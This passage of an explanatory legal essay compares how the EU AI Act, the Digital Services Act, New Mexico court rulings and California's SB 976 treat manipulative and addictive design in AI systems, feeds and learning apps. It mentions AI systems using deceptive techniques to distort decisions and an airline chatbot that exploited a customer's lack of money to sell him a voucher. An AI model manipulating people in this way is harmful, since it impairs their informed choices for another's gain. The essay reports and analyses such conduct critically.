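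- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide differently.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

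There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm. The non-binding guidelines recommend a narrow reading because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

An earlier draft of point (a) covered only subliminal techniques, which closely matched the view that manipulation must be hidden. Legislators later broadened it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. *Recital 29*, the Act's explanatory note on the two bans, now includes techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. Susser and colleagues would classify open pressure of that strength as coercion.

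The Act bans only harmful manipulation, which sets it apart from all the main philosophical accounts. The program that got people to press one button 70% of the time cost them about three cents, so it could meet every other condition for the ban and still be legal. Recital 29 mentions harm to health and finances, and it allows for harms that accumulate, which matters if a feed makes someone lose half an hour of sleep a night.

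The Future of Privacy Forum reads the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques as applying even without an intention to manipulate, and Recital 29 doesn't require an intention to cause significant harm. Requiring intent could have excused any company whose software developed such techniques on its own. In an example from the European Commission, the provider of a general-purpose chatbot that may use manipulative techniques has to take proportionate steps in advance to prevent the harm. Because this duty falls on the provider, no one has to decide whether software can intend anything.

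Point (b) covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely. Recital 29's examples of the last category are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. Learning biases that everyone shares fall outside this list, since an adult who gives too much weight to recent evidence doesn't do so because of her age or income. Most personal weaknesses also fall outside it, including the snacker's fondness for doughnuts and a learner's dread of losing a long streak.

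A shared tendency could still count as a vulnerability if someone's age makes it stronger. For example, reward sensitivity might qualify in a ten-year-old who can't yet stop playing a game that keeps rewarding her. Shared tendencies can also come under point (a), which has no list of vulnerabilities.

The Act may not cover the airline chatbot that used a customer's lack of money to sell him a voucher, which lost him $270. Being short of money may not count as a "specific economic situation", and a regulator might not consider $270 a significant harm, at least for one customer. *Regulating AI* (Zhong, 2024) identifies three subliminal and five manipulative techniques that AI systems could use, and proposes revising both requirements to protect people better.

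Neither ban covers the flashcard tutor in Case A, since it neither distorts a decision nor harms anyone. But it has no special exemption, because Recital 29 protects lawful medical treatment and ordinary advertising without mentioning teaching. To act against the feed in Case B, a regulator would have to show that a technique it uses caused significant harm. The counter in Case C only adds one each day, so it is hardly an AI system. The software that picks the reminders may be one, but the bans would apply only if it caused much more harm than an occasional late night.

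### Addictive design under the Digital Services Act

The Commission has gone further against feeds under another law, the Digital Services Act, which makes very large online platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. On 10 July 2026, it preliminarily found that Instagram and Facebook breach the Act through their "addictive design". The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) names four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. Meta, which owns both platforms, can still respond, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design* (2026) describes a similar preliminary finding against TikTok in February.

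The European Commission's case against Meta has little to do with secrecy. The Commission objects that constant new content puts the brain into "autopilot mode", and that Meta disregarded information about how long minors use its platforms at night. Its objections resemble the gentler version of Klenk's account, which he rejected, because they concern whether Meta cared what happened to its users rather than whether its methods showed them reasons.

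The changes the Commission wants are closer to the view that the learner's own judgement decides. Meta would turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, but users could turn them back on. It would also introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommendations less focused on engagement. The Commission doesn't accept every user control as sufficient, though, and found that people can easily dismiss Meta's existing time-management tools and that these tools don't meaningfully reduce use.

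Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the finding contestable and its purpose largely strategic and symbolic. The Commission hasn't yet said how to measure whether a recommender has become less focused on engagement. It is separately investigating whether "rabbit hole" effects exploit minors' vulnerabilities and inexperience, which is much closer to the view that manipulators exploit weaknesses.

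These duties apply only to platforms that distribute their users' content to the public and have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A flashcard tutor doesn't distribute content this way, and neither does the streak counter in a language app. In 2025 the Commission held a public consultation on a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that could cover such apps.

### Two juries and a nuisance order

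American courts have mostly applied older laws with no mention of manipulation. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for Instagram and YouTube. The jury also found that the companies had failed to warn users about the risks, as Scientific American reports. The plaintiffs got $6 million. Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care, so the jury didn't have to decide whether anyone had been secretive or had exploited a weakness, although the failure to warn does concern what users knew.

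A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta broke the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times. The maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation brought the total to $375 million. To count the violations, jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 had used the platforms but would have stayed away if they had been properly informed of the risks. This is very close to a test of reflective endorsement, except that the jurors had to guess how the minors would have answered.

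Judge Bryan Biedscheid then considered whether the platforms were a public nuisance. On 6 August, he ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million into a fund, most of it for treating young people over five years. Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) compares the platforms to a factory and their harms to its pollution. Under this reasoning, Biedscheid didn't need to find that Meta had manipulated anyone.

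In this kind of case, teenagers' vulnerability makes the harm worse, but it doesn't have to be the means by which Meta influences them. Meta argued that many other things damage the mental health of New Mexico's teenagers. Biedscheid answered with the "eggshell plaintiff" rule, under which someone who causes an injury is responsible for all of it, even if the victim was unusually fragile.

Even so, the trial produced some of the best evidence that a company had considered exploiting a learning regularity. An internal Meta presentation from 2020 described approval and acceptance as "huge rewards for teens" and listed likes and notifications among the things that keep them coming back. Another slide linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. The presentation also called teenagers very vulnerable because the part of the brain that would restrain their pursuit of novelty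 and reward is still immature. A European regulator would want a document like this for a case under point (b).

Biedscheid found that autoplay, infinite scroll, like counts and notifications make scrolling "irresistibly compelling" for many users. But he ordered changes to only two of these features:

| Feature | What he ordered for users under 18 | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Push notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or in school hours, with exceptions such as messages from contacts | Little connection to content |
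| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them | Little connection to content |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | No change | They affect how users see content, and rivals use them too |
| Recommendation algorithm | No change | The state's requests were vague and probably unlawful |

Biedscheid separated the features by whether there were legal obstacles to changing them, not by how manipulative or harmful they are. The obstacles were the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. He held that Section 230 didn't protect Meta from the lawsuit, because the state was complaining about design and not about users' posts. But he also cited Section 230 as a reason to leave the algorithm alone, so Meta is liable for harm from a design that the court thinks it can't order Meta to change.

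The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan testified that Meta could optimise its algorithm for educational goals, or ask users more often what they truly value. Biedscheid included this in his findings but again ordered neither change. He relied instead on information screens, some of which will teach new teenage users about rabbit holes and how to reset their recommendations.

He also limited teenagers to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, or three hours a day. Such a cap is easy to check, but like session length in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, it doesn't distinguish time well spent from time spent stuck.

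Later in August, the California Attorney General and 50 counterparts announced a proposed settlement with Meta, subject to court approval. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the settlement would generally limit teenagers to two hours a day, block their access from midnight to 6 a.m., and require an independent auditor. According to Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, some of the limits would become stricter if Meta's rivals accept similar rules. This provision partly addresses Biedscheid's worry about restricting one company alone.

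The settlement lets teenagers choose a chronological feed and turn autoplay off. EPIC, a privacy group, points out that teenagers or their parents have to select these options because neither is the default, and that many of the terms overlap with what Meta already claims to offer. The Commission, by contrast, wants autoplay off by default.

### Whether a feed is speech

California's SB 976 tries to regulate personalisation directly by barring platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds", meaning feeds personalised from their past behaviour, unless a parent consents. It also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. The law comes closest to the view that people must agree to an influence, with parents deciding for their children. It doesn't require anyone to show that a particular feed is deceptive or harmful.

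Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that curating a feed is a form of speech, relying on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated platforms' content moderation decisions as protected expression. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* that on 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law while the case continues. Davila accepted that a decision to ban posts about self-harm expresses a value. But when a platform shows someone cat videos because software predicts that she'll watch them, it isn't expressing its managers' opinion of cats. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

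Defenders of feeds also often compare personalisation to a mirror, but here the comparison counted against the companies, because a mirror expresses no message that could be protected. The comparison need not weaken California's case by implying that feeds are as harmless as mirrors. Davila's argument requires only that a feed express no message, and a feed without one could still change its users, as a slot machine can.

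Companies that insist their feeds are speech also risk making it harder to disclaim responsibility for them. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, one of the cases Biedscheid cited, a federal appeals court treated TikTok's algorithm as the company's own expressive activity. Section 230 covers only other people's content, so the court held that it didn't protect TikTok when the algorithm promoted a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old, who died attempting it.

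The dispute over SB 976 is now before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In October, California's attorney general argued there that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children", according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

Some people who worry about feeds still want personalisation. Larry Magid, an online-safety advocate who advises Meta, told Sataua (2026) for *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* that he had switched his Facebook feed to chronological order, found it boring, and gone back to the algorithm because it was benefiting him in some ways. He would make recommendations less aggressive and base them more on the friends and interests people have chosen. Under SB 976, a 15-year-old who also preferred the algorithmic feed would need a parent's permission to use it.

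### Paint drying

Free-speech critics think that rules about design are really rules about content. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick imagines an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, but on which every post is a video of paint drying. Nobody would become addicted to it, he argues, so these features do harm only through the posts they deliver. He quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who calls the line between design choices and publishing decisions "illusory". Masnick fears that courts will apply the reasoning behind the Meta verdicts to small forums and search engines, which also have to choose an order for what they show.

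Masnick's thought experiment shows that content matters, but it doesn't show that design is irrelevant, because it changes only the videos. Testing autoplay's effect would require keeping the videos the same and turning autoplay off for half of the users. If those users stopped an hour earlier, autoplay would be responsible for the extra hour, even though it wouldn't have kept anyone up watching videos of paint.

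The critics have a stronger case about ranking, because any change to a ranking changes what users see first. A law against "engagement-driven" ranking would also lead platforms to show fewer angry political posts, and a government might want that for its own reasons. Biedscheid was probably right to treat the algorithm as closely tied to content. It is more doubtful that he was right to put autoplay in the same category, because a platform can play the same videos in the same order and wait for a tap between them.

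### Spanish streaks and social-media streaks

No rule here separates an educational streak from a social-media one by what the streak is for. They separate products by the kind of service, the age of the user or the amount of harm:

| Rule | Closest account of manipulation | A: flashcard tutor | B: feed | C: streak app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, point (a) | Hidden or irresistible influence, plus significant harm | Allowed | Banned only with proof of significant harm | Same for reminders, but the counter is probably not AI |
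| AI Act, point (b) | Exploiting a weakness, from a short list | Allowed | Possibly banned for children | Possibly banned for children if AI drives it |
| Digital Services Act | Carelessness about effects on users | Not covered | Covered on very large platforms | Not covered |
| New Mexico order | None, since it concerns harm to the public | Not covered | Some limits, for Meta only | Not covered |
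| SB 976 | Lack of consent, with parents deciding | Not covered | Covered for minors | Not covered |

SB 976 does not cover the flashcard tutor because the law's definition of a feed includes only media that users generate or share. The tutor chooses cards based on a student's past behaviour, just as a feed chooses posts, but the company wrote the cards. If the app began recommending decks made by other students, it might come under the law even if its objective stayed the same.

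Another part of Article 5 is stricter on education than on feeds. The European Commission says it bans using AI to infer emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A school's AI tutor therefore couldn't analyze pupils' faces to see who was bored and needed a harder problem, though the ban doesn't stop a feed from doing the same to a child at home.

The closest American case to one about streaks is *Lemmon v. Snap*, which the New Mexico First Judicial District Court also cites. Snapchat had a filter that displayed the user's speed, and it rewarded users for achievements it didn't specify. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 didn't protect the company from a claim that this combination encouraged dangerous driving. The complaint was about what the rewards led people to do, not about rewards in general. On that reasoning, a language app's educational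 purpose wouldn't settle a similar claim against it. A child who stays up until midnight for a Spanish lesson loses as much sleep as one who stays up to send a photo, and a lawsuit by her parents would focus first on that loss.
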